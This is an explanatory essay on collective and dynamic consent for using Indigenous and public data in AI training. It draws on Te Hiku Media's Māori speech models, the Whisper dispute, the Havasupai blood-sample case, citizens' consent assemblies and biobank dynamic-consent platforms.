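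The working group used "data actors" to mean everything that handles data, including software and devices, but held the humans in charge responsible for all of them. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the group, calls provenance "the first step" towards Indigenous governance of data. In *IEEE Provenance*, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance says it expects many more standards to follow.

An IEEE recommended practice is voluntary unless a law, a funder or a contract makes it binding. A developer could follow this one by recording exactly which people the stories came from, and then train on the stories without asking those people. The record would still be useful, because the developer could no longer claim not to know where the stories came from, and the community would know whom to approach.

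### Local rules first

In July 2025 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published *CARE Directs Us Home*, a communiqué reviewing the first six years of CARE. *CARE Directs Us Home* calls CARE a minimum standard for all Indigenous data, old and new. It says institutions should give priority to a people's own rules where they exist, so that the institutions answer to specific rights-holders and not to a general principle. Communities without such rules can use CARE to give outsiders specific guidance.

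The Cherokee Nation, which has more than 450,000 citizens, has gone further than general principles. *AI Reflections* (University of British Columbia, 2025) reports that a task force the Nation convened in late 2024 recommended governance committees and an AI questionnaire for any company that wants to work with the Nation.

Local rules are hard for the developer of a general-purpose model to follow. Carroll and colleagues cite a UN estimate of more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures. A museum can learn the rules of the few peoples whose objects it holds, but a developer that scrapes the web would first have to find out whose data it has. That requires machine-readable provenance records, which most of its data lack. One can conclude either that the requirement is unrealistic or that developers should not scrape data whose owners they cannot identify. The communiqué mentions emerging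 technologies but gives no specific instructions for AI training.

The alliance began to fill that gap at a workshop in Texcoco, Mexico, in February 2026. About 60 people attended and spent the final day on a new communiqué with guidelines for Indigenous data governance in AI development and use (Whakauae, *Global Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence gathering*, 2026). At the end of April, Whakauae expected the communiqué to be released "in the coming months". Many participants plan to meet again in New Zealand in February 2027.

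### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, offers an example of continuing control. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku decided to train software to do it. It worked on the project, Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"), with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, and New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund paid for it.

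Te Hiku began by explaining the project to elders and asking them to come to the station and read phrases aloud, because it needed both their support and voices like those in the archive. The elders could not provide enough speech on their own, so Te Hiku ran a public campaign to reach children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. Because the volunteers read prepared phrases, their recordings came with matching text, which a speech recognition system needs for training. The community with 500 hours of stories would have more audio but would first have to transcribe some of it.

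The contributors knew who was asking and what the first tool would do. Te Hiku built Kaituhi, an online transcription service. Te Hiku's Papa Reo project has since added transcription of mixed Māori and English and a tool that assesses pronunciation in real time. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the speech recognition system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for bilingual speech.

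Te Hiku kept control of the recordings because it regards itself as their guardian and had promised to use them only for the benefit of Māori. Supporters of open data might have preferred that it publish them for anyone to train on. Keoni Mahelona, who founded Papa Reo with Peter-Lucas Jones, calls data "the last frontier of colonization". Both founders think AI could either strengthen the dominance of languages such as English or help Māori reclaim a place in the digital world, so they have a reason to want Māori to build the tools.

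Te Hiku Media wrote this guardianship (*kaitiakitanga*) into a licence. The Kaitiakitanga licence covers the data and the models and tools built from them, and it allows use only by those whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. The version for Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription service, also bars people from using it to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that clause, a company could send Kaituhi thousands of hours of audio and train a rival model on the transcripts.

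The licence is strongest where Te Hiku also controls access. Kaituhi sends users' audio through Papa Reo's own software interface, so users can receive a transcript without getting a copy of the model. Te Hiku should be able to cut off a customer if it notices them breaking the rules. But someone who copies Māori speech from a video site has never accepted the licence. Copyright might still protect the recording, but Longpre and colleagues describe the legal status of AI training data as unsettled, and countries allow different exceptions. The copyright may also belong to an outsider.

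The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku's models use only material that people contributed with full consent, from an archive with around 1,000 hours of Māori speakers. The campaign's volunteers clearly gave that consent. It is less clear that speakers in the older recordings did, since someone interviewed on radio in the 1990s could hardly have agreed then to train speech software. If Te Hiku trained on such interviews, it either asked again or relied on its authority as guardian. CARE gives some basis for relying on that authority, though A1 would still require consent to the new use. A strict reading of FPIC would require Te Hiku to ask.

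### The dispute over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI launched Whisper, a speech recognition model that transcribes dozens of languages and translates them into English. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio was only 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's campaign had collected.

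Papa Reo responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. The essay, as quoted by Willison (2023), asks where the makers of Whisper and of FLEURS, a multilingual speech dataset, got their Indigenous data and who gave them access to it. It also asks who gave them the right to create a derived work and then "open source the derivation". OpenAI had already released Whisper's weights, so no one could have withdrawn the model from circulation, whatever the answers were.

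Whisper's defenders can point out that the audio was already online and that a free transcription tool is useful to Māori speakers. The experts Chandran cites accept that such tools can help preserve and revive languages, but they object to gathering the data without consent, which they think could lead to abuse and distort Indigenous culture. The total of 1,381 hours illustrates the loss of provenance because it gives the amount of Māori audio but not who was speaking or on what terms.

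Te Hiku's approach is limited because it can control its own archive, but not every recording of a language that many people speak and broadcast. Even if Te Hiku refused every request from OpenAI, OpenAI could still train Whisper on Māori from other sources. A people whose language survives in only a few recordings would have more power, because a developer that could not obtain those recordings would have little else to train on.

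The same problem has also arisen in music. Waatea News' *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (2026) reports that AI training datasets appear to include works by prominent Māori artists such as Stan Walker and Maisey Rika. Lynell Tuffery Huria, an expert on Indigenous intellectual property, told Waatea that the concerns extend well beyond copyright to cultural authority and the protection of Indigenous knowledge.

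### Purpose-built models

Te Hiku avoided much of the difficulty with consent by building narrow tools. Someone who reads a phrase aloud for a transcription service can understand what the service will do, and Te Hiku still runs the service after collecting the recording. It can decide whether a new use, such as pronunciation assessment, fits what it promised contributors. Contributors have to trust Te Hiku's judgment rather than that of everyone who might obtain the model's weights.

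Other peoples have built or commissioned models in a similar way. The Heiltsuk Nation in Canada worked with the Pacific Salmon Foundation, Simon Fraser University and others on SalmonVision, which counts fish in images from weirs that the Nation built to traditional designs. UBC reports that the counts help the Heiltsuk and other First Nations decide during the season how many salmon they can take. The Indigenous Data Alliance's *It’s Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026) recommends small, specialised language models that run offline and are trained on datasets a community controls.

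These tools replace only part of what a general-purpose model offers. SalmonVision cannot explain a medical letter in Heiltsuk, and Kaituhi was not built to help a pupil with chemistry homework in Māori. People who want such help will use general-purpose models, whether or not those models were trained on the language with permission. If the models use the language badly, their mistakes may spread, but if they use it well, fewer people may need the community's own tool.

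A purpose-built model may also depend on a general-purpose one. A small organisation can save a lot of money by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model, but that model may have been trained on another community's recordings without consent. A community that wanted to apply CARE consistently would have to ask where its starting model's training data came from, and often nobody would know.

Communities need resources to host their own data and models. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) describes how the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to recover data that others have taken about their land and water and host it on their own land. They would need equipment, people to maintain it, and electricity. In another project, the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan decided not to release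 a Māori voice model publicly and is discussing its guardianship with three iwi (tribes). Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated the hosting and computing power to run the model for one year.

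## Who can consent for a people or a public

Keegan is consulting three iwi about the voice model, but many more share the Māori language. Anyone who seeks collective consent has to choose whom to ask, and the choice usually leaves out someone with a stake in the answer. A developer could avoid this choice by asking each contributor separately, but individual consent is enough only if what each person contributes belongs to them alone.

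### What one signature gives away

A person who gives DNA to a laboratory also reveals information about their parents, siblings and children, who did not consent. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* cites a warning by Tsosie and colleagues that individual consent overlooks the risks to small Indigenous populations, because one member's genome can support conclusions about the whole community.

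Recording speech or stories can affect people other than the speaker. If a storyteller records an hour of speech for a developer, the voice is her own, so cloning it mainly threatens her. But the grammar and vocabulary belong to everyone who speaks the language, and a few fluent speakers might supply enough of both to build software that transcribes their neighbours. If she tells a restricted story, the others who know it can no longer keep it secret.

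### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010), in a joint statement at the end of their dispute, put the Tribe's membership at about 650.

John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU), had worked with the Havasupai Tribe since 1963. In 1989 a member asked him to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which takes most of its facts from an independent investigation, describes what followed. Martin approached a geneticist, Therese Markow, who wanted to study schizophrenia as well. He told her the Havasupai probably would not be interested but did not rule it out. Markow almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia among them and won it.

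In May 1990, the Havasupai tribal council authorised research into a genetic link to diabetes (Kabata, *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, 2024). The Havasupai alleged that the researchers met the council several times without mentioning any other purpose (Chicago-Kent College of Law, *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe*, 2009). Between 1990 and 1992, the researchers took blood from more than 200 people. In return, Arizona State University let 15 members of the tribe attend some summer courses for free.

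The consent form covered much more than diabetes, allowing the researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. Markow later testified that donors had also heard a script naming diabetes, schizophrenia and depression, which the Arizona Board of Regents' *Joint Answering Brief* (2008) quotes. The donors understood the research more narrowly. Many spoke no English, and they took part because they believed they "might get a cure" for diabetes, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief*, by their lawyers Flores, Hanlon and colleagues (2008), adds that the Havasupai at first resisted giving blood and that many agreed because they had long trusted ASU's researchers.

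The search for a diabetes gene soon failed. Markow reported in November 1991 that the Havasupai varied too little genetically for genes to explain who had the disease. But researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the blood for at least four doctoral dissertations and for papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. Kabata reports that the later investigation found 23 publications, only eight of them about diabetes.

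In a 1997 letter to the council about the diabetes project, Martin mentioned that a student had examined genes with a possible role in depression and schizophrenia, and that a grant for this work had also paid for the blood sampling. He added that Markow had not continued the work because the Havasupai had said they were not interested in more behavioural research. The university's lawyers later cited the letter as evidence that the Tribe had known of other studies. But the letter reached the council years after the donors gave blood, and it shows that the researchers knew of the Tribe's reluctance.

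In 2003 Martin learned that another student was finishing a dissertation based on the samples and complained to the university. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the Tribe, attended the student's defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission. According to the court, she got no clear answer. That May, the Tribe banished all ASU employees from its reservation.

Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004, and the Tribe sued separately in March. A federal court dismissed the claims the Tribe had brought on its members' behalf but let the Tribe pursue its own. A state court then dismissed both cases because the plaintiffs had not explained the sums they demanded, $10 million and $50 million, in the notices that Arizona requires before anyone sues a public body. The appeals court reversed the dismissals in 2008 but ruled only on the notices, not on whether the donors had consented.

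The parties settled in April 2010, before any trial. The Board of Regents apologised, paid $700,000 to 41 members and agreed to return the blood. It also promised scholarships and help finding money for a clinic and a high school. Harmon (2010) reports in *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA* that 151 samples were still in a university freezer and that the university had spent $1.7 million fighting the lawsuits. Markow defended her conduct as ethical and said, "I was doing good science". Mello and Wolf (2010) point out in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to store samples and reuse them in unrelated studies.

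### Which consent failed

Whether donors validly consented to the schizophrenia research depends partly on whose account one believes. The form's wording arguably covered it, and ASU's ethics board had approved studies of schizophrenia as well as diabetes, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. If donors heard and understood the script, their individual consent may have been valid. If they thought they were helping only with diabetes, they had signed a form they didn't understand. Either way, the research lacked collective consent, because the council had authorised only diabetes research.

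Neither consent covered the migration research, since ancient migration is not a cause of any disorder. The Havasupai believe that they originated in the Grand Canyon, and The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* reports that this history underlies their sovereignty and their claim to be the Canyon's guardians. A study that traces their ancestors to Asia is about every member, including the hundreds who gave no blood. Even if better forms had secured every donor's informed consent, the donors could not have consented for the other members.

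The schizophrenia research was also foreseen. Markow had planned it before anyone drew blood, so the researchers could easily have asked the council about it. The case shows what happens when researchers fail to disclose a use they have in mind. A developer that cannot foresee a use has a better excuse for not disclosing it, but would still need the people's permission once the use appeared.

Collective consent at the start is not enough either. In 1985 a researcher from the University of British Columbia collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth in Canada for a study of arthritis. Kabata reports that the leaders and every donor signed written consents. When the researcher changed universities, he took the blood with him, first to Utah and then to Oxford, where other scientists used it to study viruses and population genetics. The Nuu-chah-nulth found out in 2000. They had the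 samples returned to British Columbia in 2004 and set up their own ethics committee.

### Research review by tribes

Many tribes in the United States now require researchers to go through a similar body. According to *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention*, a tribe can approve or reject each part of a study on its land. It generally also requires progress reports, a signed agreement on who owns the data, and its permission before the researchers publish. These powers also cover data without names and aggregate figures. The Arizona Board of Regents adopted a policy on consulting tribes in 2018, eight years after the Havasupai settlement.

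This kind of review would suit AI training better than a single consent form. A tribal board could treat the release of model weights as a publication that needs its permission, even if the developer had removed everyone's names. However, a tribe's legal power is strongest on its own land. The Havasupai could keep ASU's employees out of the Canyon, but they needed lawyers and seven years to recover their blood samples from ASU. A developer may download recordings from an archive without ever entering the reservation.

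### Which body speaks

Some philosophers doubt that researchers should seek a group's permission. Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, argued that population geneticists really study "demes", or breeding populations, which have no moral standing and which researchers cannot identify before the research begins. A tribe does have moral standing, but scientists who ask it to stand in for a deme expose it to risks that its approval cannot protect it from. Juengst would rather study populations without targeting social groups, or find other ways to protect those groups. If neither is possible, individuals might have to protect the groups they care about, and scientists would have to warn them that they need to do so.

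The first objection hardly applies to the Havasupai, whom the researchers had chosen by name and approached through their council. It is a bigger problem for a developer that scrapes the web, because it won't know which peoples are in its data until it looks. Juengst's point about protection is harder to answer. If a neighbouring people with the same ancestors agreed to a migration study, the results might contradict Havasupai history even if the Havasupai council had refused. But a refusal would have kept Havasupai blood, handprints and medical records out of the study, so asking would have done some good.

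A people may also lack a body that everyone accepts. In 2009 researchers sequenced the genome of one San man from Namibia and parts of the genomes of three others. The four, all elders of their communities, consented on video because they could not read or write. Universities and the Namibian health ministry had approved the work. According to Kabata, a regional San organisation, WIMSA, then objected that nobody had asked the San leadership. But San people live in several countries, and the South African San Council covers only one. Even there, a researcher found that the San he or she studied made their own decisions without consulting the council. The organisations also objected to the word "bushmen", which the researchers said the participants had chosen for themselves.

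Governments sometimes settle who can consent for a people by recognising one body, but a developer that asked only recognised bodies would leave people out. *Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty* counts 574 federally recognised tribes in the United States and about 400 without recognition. The developer would do better to ask speakers and storytellers who they think must approve, and to treat disagreement among them as a reason to wait.

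### Members who disagree or live elsewhere

Collective consent can be combined with individual consent. *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, a 2026 review, recommends that researchers obtain consent from the community's governing organisations first and then ask each person. In *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, a study of a Yoruba community in Nigeria, three of four elders and most focus-group members said that people were free to decide for themselves regardless of what the community's ruler had approved. But *Ask the people* reports that participants in workshops on genomic research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples could not agree on whether to expect collective or individual consent.

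Individual consent and group approval can also work together after samples are collected. *Diabetes and related conditions in urban Indigenous people* describes a study in Darwin, Australia, that gave each donor three options for leftover blood: the researchers could destroy it, keep it but ask the donor before any new use, or keep it and use it with approval from the study's "ISG" and an ethics committee. Donors could therefore leave later decisions to the ISG and the committee without binding other donors.

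A storyteller who disagrees with the community's decision to contribute the 500 hours of recordings should be able to withdraw her own, because the model could imitate her voice. If the community refuses and she wants to contribute, she could reasonably offer her own life story, and it would be oppressive to forbid her to speak her language to a telephone. She has a weaker claim to offer a restricted story, because others hold it too. Even if both the community and the storyteller must consent, a storyteller in a village of a few hundred people may find it hard to refuse once the council has agreed.

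About 71% of tribal citizens in the United States live outside tribal lands, partly because federal policies moved people to cities, according to *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who recruit in those cities can collect DNA from a tribe's citizens without approaching its government. At the workshop, held online in March and April 2021, 36 people with experience in fields such as genetics, law and tribal health discussed who should oversee that research.

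Attendees repeatedly raised solidarity, which one described as "caring for members of the group". On this view, a tribe's duty to protect its citizens extends beyond the reservation. Attendees thought a few participants could compromise information about the whole group, and that individual rights should not take precedence over preventing collective harm. They wanted researchers to begin talks with what data they would collect and what would happen to it, instead of how to recruit people. Some also wanted protection for peoples without federal recognition, and across national borders.

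This is a good argument for giving tribes a say in studies that name them or draw conclusions about them. It is less convincing when a tribal citizen in Phoenix wants to join a cancer trial that will never mention the tribe. The attendees recognised that solidarity conflicts with the priority many Americans give to individual liberty. Most of them were specialists in the field, so the workshop doesn't show how many tribal citizens in cities would want their tribe to review such decisions.

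A researcher can often separate the two kinds of study by leaving the tribe's name out of the analysis. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot promise this separation, because a user may later ask the model about the tribe, and the answer may draw on what tribe members contributed.

### When a neighbouring people refuses

Suppose a second people live downriver from the community with the recordings. They speak a close dialect of the same language and tell the same cycle of winter stories, which take up 60 of the 500 hours. The community agrees to train a model on the recordings, but the downriver people refuse.

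The parties do not have to treat all the recordings alike. It would be unfair if the refusal kept the community from building even a transcription tool from the 440 hours of its own family histories, but it would also be unfair to ignore the refusal when a model could reveal the downriver people's restricted stories to anyone.

The developer should leave out the winter stories unless both peoples agree. The community would lose 12% of its data, but including the stories would take something from the downriver people that they cannot get back. The community should decide about the other 440 hours, because its claim to its own histories does not depend on its neighbours.

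The model would still learn the shared language and would probably work on downriver speech too. That matters little if the community runs a transcription tool on its own computer and decides who may have an account. If the developer released the weights, anyone could transcribe the downriver people's broadcasts or search their old recordings. The downriver people should have a say in that decision. It is less clear whether they should be able to prevent the release, since the community may badly want a tool that its scattered members can download. The case for waiting is that the two peoples could still release the weights later, whereas a release cannot be undone.

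A developer can't consult a downriver people who tell the same stories unless it knows they exist. An archive may list only the village where a linguist made the recordings, so the developer should ask the storytellers who else tells these stories before it copies anything. The storytellers may disagree, and the people they name may have no council. Even so, asking before training is much easier than learning about another people when they object afterwards.

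### Assemblies for a public without a government

People who upload photographs to a website have no council to consent for them. For such publics, *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly chosen people decide for everyone a proposed use of data would affect. The paper is speculative design, which works out an imagined future in detail. The researchers did not run an assembly, and they invented the decisions in their examples.

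A company or regulator would start the process by submitting a written request describing the proposed use, its purpose and its possible effects. A neutral body, perhaps a national data-protection authority, would organise the assembly. Organisers of existing citizens' assemblies usually invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then hold lotteries among the volunteers to select 30 to 200 members who resemble the population in age, gender and other characteristics. Kyi and colleagues would also balance members' attitudes to privacy and hold separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns.

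Members would next hear evidence from the company, regulators, lawyers and campaign groups, and question them. In existing assemblies this takes from a day to a few months. They would then deliberate in small groups and full sessions with a neutral facilitator, and could negotiate terms with the company. They would normally decide about a purpose, such as measuring the effect of advertisements, because holding an assembly for every company would be impractical.

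The assembly could accept the request, reject it or accept it on conditions, such as a limit on how long companies keep the data. It would pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of members supported. The proposal leaves open what happens if 60% vote yes. If the assembly's approval is meant to serve as consent, the company should not be allowed to use the data in that case. A new assembly would meet when the technology or the law changed, and individuals could opt out.

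In one example, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for their users' photographs to train a generative AI model. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before they could have known about such models. The platforms cannot trace everyone concerned, because some users have deleted their accounts and many posted pictures of other people. They ask for an assembly, which includes people who never used the platforms. The data-protection authority also holds a second assembly for women and racialised people because of how AI systems have affected them. After hearing from the companies and independent experts, the assembly refuses, deciding that the old consent does not cover a technology users did not know could arise.

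In a second example, website operators want to record how people use their pages. The assembly agrees so long as they use the data to improve accessibility and functionality, but it refuses to let them run experiments on users or design addictive interfaces.

The researchers wrote both endings, so the examples show how an assembly could work but not how real people would vote. In assemblies on other subjects, 75% of the proposed policies had more than 90% agreement, according to a study by Lage and colleagues that Kyi and colleagues cite. It would be risky to expect the same when a company has money at stake and the members' own photographs are in the dataset.

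The right to opt out is also weaker than it sounds. The platforms ask for an assembly because they cannot find everyone in the pictures. For the same reason, a woman who appears in a stranger's holiday photograph could not easily have it removed, even if she knew about the decision.

### A council and an assembly compared

A tribal council has authority because the people it governs gave it that role, and it will still exist if something goes wrong later. Havasupai council members serve two-year terms, according to the University of Arizona's *Havasupai Tribe*, so voters can soon replace them. A citizens' assembly gets its authority from whoever convenes it. Its members are not accountable to voters, and their claim to speak for the public rests on their resemblance to it.

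A randomly selected national assembly may not represent small groups. If a people makes up 0.1% of a country's population, the chance that a simple random panel of 100 includes at least one of its members is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Even if one were chosen, that member alone could not block a 75% majority. In a separate assembly for that people, its members would not be outnumbered, but if the people already has a government, a regulator that set up an assembly instead would be choosing the people's representatives for it. A national assembly therefore cannot give free, prior and informed consent on an Indigenous people's behalf.

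The council also knows more about what is at stake. A randomly chosen panel would not have seen as quickly as the Havasupai did why a migration study mattered. But the council depended on the researchers to tell it what they planned, whereas an assembly would hear from independent experts who could contradict the company. A council could get similar advice by questioning its own geneticist or engineer before deciding.

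Councils and assemblies differ most in their power to refuse. A council can withhold samples, close its land to researchers and turn down their next project. An assembly would make recommendations, which regulators and companies could reject if they explained why. In the photograph example, the platforms already have the pictures, so an assembly could not withhold them. Kyi and colleagues suggest giving assemblies' decisions more force through codes of conduct under the GDPR or a new legal ground for using data. They concede that a collective decision fits poorly with the GDPR's requirement for specific individual consent, and suggest that assemblies might instead set defaults that each person could change.

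### Whether a group can foresee more

A group can notice dangers that one person would miss. Suppose each member of an assembly has a 5% chance of thinking of a particular misuse. If 100 members think independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is about 99.4%. The real figure would be lower, because the members hear the same experts and share many assumptions. A smaller council of elders might do better if its members know different stories and families.

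Adding members helps only with uses that somebody could foresee. An assembly that met in 2010 to discuss "sharing data with third parties" would probably not have thought of image generators either. The assembly in the example can give a sensible answer because the platforms ask it after the technology exists.

A group can deal with unknown uses better than a person given a consent form. It has enough bargaining power to demand that the developer ask again before any unlisted use, which no single user could get from a large company. A council would still be there to answer these later requests, but an assembly would have disbanded, and its replacement members would need to learn the subject from the beginning.

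## Dynamic consent: asking again as uses appear

A council can answer later requests only if the developer sends them and waits for a reply. Dynamic consent organises this exchange so that people can decide about a use when it appears instead of trying to foresee it. Most experience with dynamic consent comes from medical research, where people usually answer for themselves.

The term "dynamic consent" dates from a 2008 project that aimed to let people turn consent on and off "as easily as turning on a tap", according to Teare, Prictor and Kaye's *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (2020). Biobanks were one of the project's three test cases.

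### From enrolment to audit

In *Dwarna*, Mamo, Martin and colleagues (2019) present a prototype web portal of the same name for the Malta Biobank. Someone who wants to take part fills in a short online form and then visits the biobank, where the manager explains the procedure. They sign a consent form for storage and give a sample. The biobank then assigns them a pseudonym and emails them a login.

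From then on, the portal lists current studies, each with a page giving the researchers' names and aims. Before answering yes or no, the person must pass a short quiz on what they are agreeing to and their rights. They can change their answer at any time, but must pass the quiz again to do so. This may prevent careless agreement, but it also means someone who fails the quiz cannot use the portal to withdraw from a study.

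The biobank enforces the answers. Its manager can see who has agreed to each study and therefore which samples researchers may use. For auditing, Dwarna records every change of consent and its time on a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to alter. The log contains random identifiers instead of names. An auditor can use it to verify what a person answered and when. Checking that researchers followed those answers would also require records of what they did with the samples. A withdrawal applies only to future uses, because the biobank usually cannot remove data that researchers have already processed.

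Other systems store general preferences, so staff can check a new request against them without contacting anyone. The research network Australian Genomics runs a system called CTRL, which asks people which kinds of organisation may use their data and for which kinds of research. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure".

### Strong and weak forms

People use "dynamic consent" to mean two different things, as Bruns and Winkler (2024) point out in *Dynamic consent*. In the strong form, researchers need new consent from each donor for every study, and broad consent is no longer an option. In the weak form, a website or app is only a means of communication. Donors who have given broad consent can use it to follow the research, change some choices or withdraw.

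Meta-consent lets people choose how they want to be asked. A storyteller might give broad consent to language teaching but want a separate request for every commercial use. Ploug and Holm tested the idea in Denmark with a smartphone application, as reported in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017). In their full proposal, people would state their preferences when they reached adulthood and receive a reminder every few years to review them.

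The main critics of dynamic consent attack its strong form, while most of the systems with published results are closer to the weak one. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (2019) argues that a platform has the benefits and drawbacks of whatever kind of consent it delivers, so one that asks donors about every study will have the problems of specific consent, however good its software is.

### How often people change their choices

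The longest-running example is the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study in northern Italy, which has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) explains that Italian law required specific consent, and renewed consent for new studies, but asking everyone again by conventional means would have cost too much. CHRIS therefore combined broad consent to research in four areas of health with choices that participants could change online or by telephone.

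Between 2011 and 2018, 13,393 adults joined the study, and only 22 of them changed any choice. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, but one came more than five years later. Almost everyone allowed data sharing, but about 14% wanted the study to destroy or anonymise their samples and data if they died or became incapacitated, instead of continuing to use them. The options were therefore useful to some people at the start, even if they never changed their choices.

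Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CTRL*, offered the Australian platform to people in a study of inherited heart conditions. Of the 600 people in the study, 91 (15%) registered. They had all joined the study already, and CTRL was an optional addition, so the figure does not mean that 85% rejected dynamic consent. Those who registered differed in what they would allow:

- 82% let universities use their data, and 45% let companies do so.
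- 68% accepted research on populations and ancestry.
- 44% restricted research to their own condition.
- 64% wanted a message every time the study shared their data for new research.

Australian Genomics later sent such messages to 50 people, five of whom received two. None of the 50 logged back in. In more than two years, no user returned to change a choice, and 78% logged in only once. Most did not finish the three-minute introductory video.

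Teare and colleagues report that most participants in RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, have not updated their choices either. They suggest that participants may be satisfied with their original answers or may not care enough to revisit them. We cannot tell which is right from the low numbers alone. Participants in CTRL had little reason to respond to its messages, which were about sharing they had already permitted. A storyteller who learned that a company wanted to sell her cloned voice would have much more reason to respond.

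Some people would prefer not to have a dynamic consent system. EXCEED, a health study of more than 10,000 people in and around Leicester, considered adding one. Wallace and Miola (2021), in *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, held four small focus groups, one of which ended up with only one person. Participants liked the idea of updating their details and seeing results, but Wallace and Miola found no strong support for the system. One man said he had already consented and asked the researchers not to "bother us with lots and lots of questions".

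These were committed volunteers who trusted the researchers, so other people might feel differently. Even this man worried that universities might come under political pressure in five or ten years. Someone who trusts an institution today may still want a way to reconsider if it changes.

There is little strong evidence on how well dynamic consent works. Lay, Gasparini and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent*, screened 1,611 papers and found only 12 that reported participants' or researchers' experiences of it. They identified 31 benefits and eight challenges in those 12 papers, but most of the papers were qualitative, so the counts do not measure the size of any effect. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026) describes existing systems as limited to specific settings and leaves open whether they could work for large, cross-border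 collections of health data.

### Fatigue, exclusion and lost data

Critics expect frequent requests to wear people down. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (2022) warns that people may start to agree without reading, as they do with privacy notices on websites. Their consent would then be something like blanket consent, but would cost more to collect.

Teare and colleagues reply that a research platform can group minor choices and interrupt people only for important ones, whereas every website shows its own privacy notice. Haas and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue, but participants received at most two messages, which were unlikely to tire anyone. Participants in EXCEED thought two or three requests a year would be about the limit.

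A digital system may also exclude people who lack a computer or are not confident using one. In the Australian trial, age and education made no clear difference to who registered, but everyone had already joined a research study, and the researchers had no reliable data on ethnicity. Older participants in CHRIS found the platform harder to use, so staff helped them in person and accepted changes by telephone. That seems a good solution, though it makes the system more expensive. A people whose elders make decisions at meetings would need similar arrangements.

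Researchers also fear losing data when donors change their minds. A working group on brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells, declined to recommend dynamic consent for wide use. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (2025), the group predicted that scientists would avoid cell lines whose donors could change their consent. AI developers could avoid recordings for the same reason. The results from CHRIS suggest that changes of mind are rare, but they provide little evidence of how many people would fail to answer if researchers needed new consent for every study.

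### Who should decide when to ask

Mark Sheehan, whose restaurant example supports broad consent, raises a deeper objection with Thompson and other colleagues in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (2019). They accept that people must be free to join a study or stay out, but deny that this gives participants authority over how the study involves them.

Sheehan and colleagues compare three cases. An airline passenger chooses whether to board but cannot redirect the plane once it starts to taxi. A volunteer on an overseas aid programme accepts the organisers' plan because other people depend on it. Customers in a sandwich shop choose every filling because lunch concerns only them. Sheehan and colleagues think medical research is more like the aid programme, and that researchers and a governance body should design the research and decide when to consult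 participants. Participants would give broad consent and keep a right to withdraw.

Mascalzoni and colleagues answer that critics have misunderstood how dynamic consent works. In CHRIS, participants choose within limits set by the study's governance and do not redesign the research. The two sides disagree less than they suggest, since Sheehan and colleagues would also let researchers build in new requests for consent. They mainly disagree about whether participants are entitled to those requests or receive them at the researchers' discretion.

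The authority argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model. An airline passenger knows the destination and an aid volunteer knows the programme's purpose, but the community with 500 hours of recordings would not know what they would be used for. Sheehan and colleagues base researchers' authority on their expertise, independent governance and the public benefit of medical research. A company deciding whether to sell synthetic voices to insurers may have none of these. The CARE principles also give Indigenous peoples authority over their data, so a developer could not assume that it was entitled to decide when to ask for consent.

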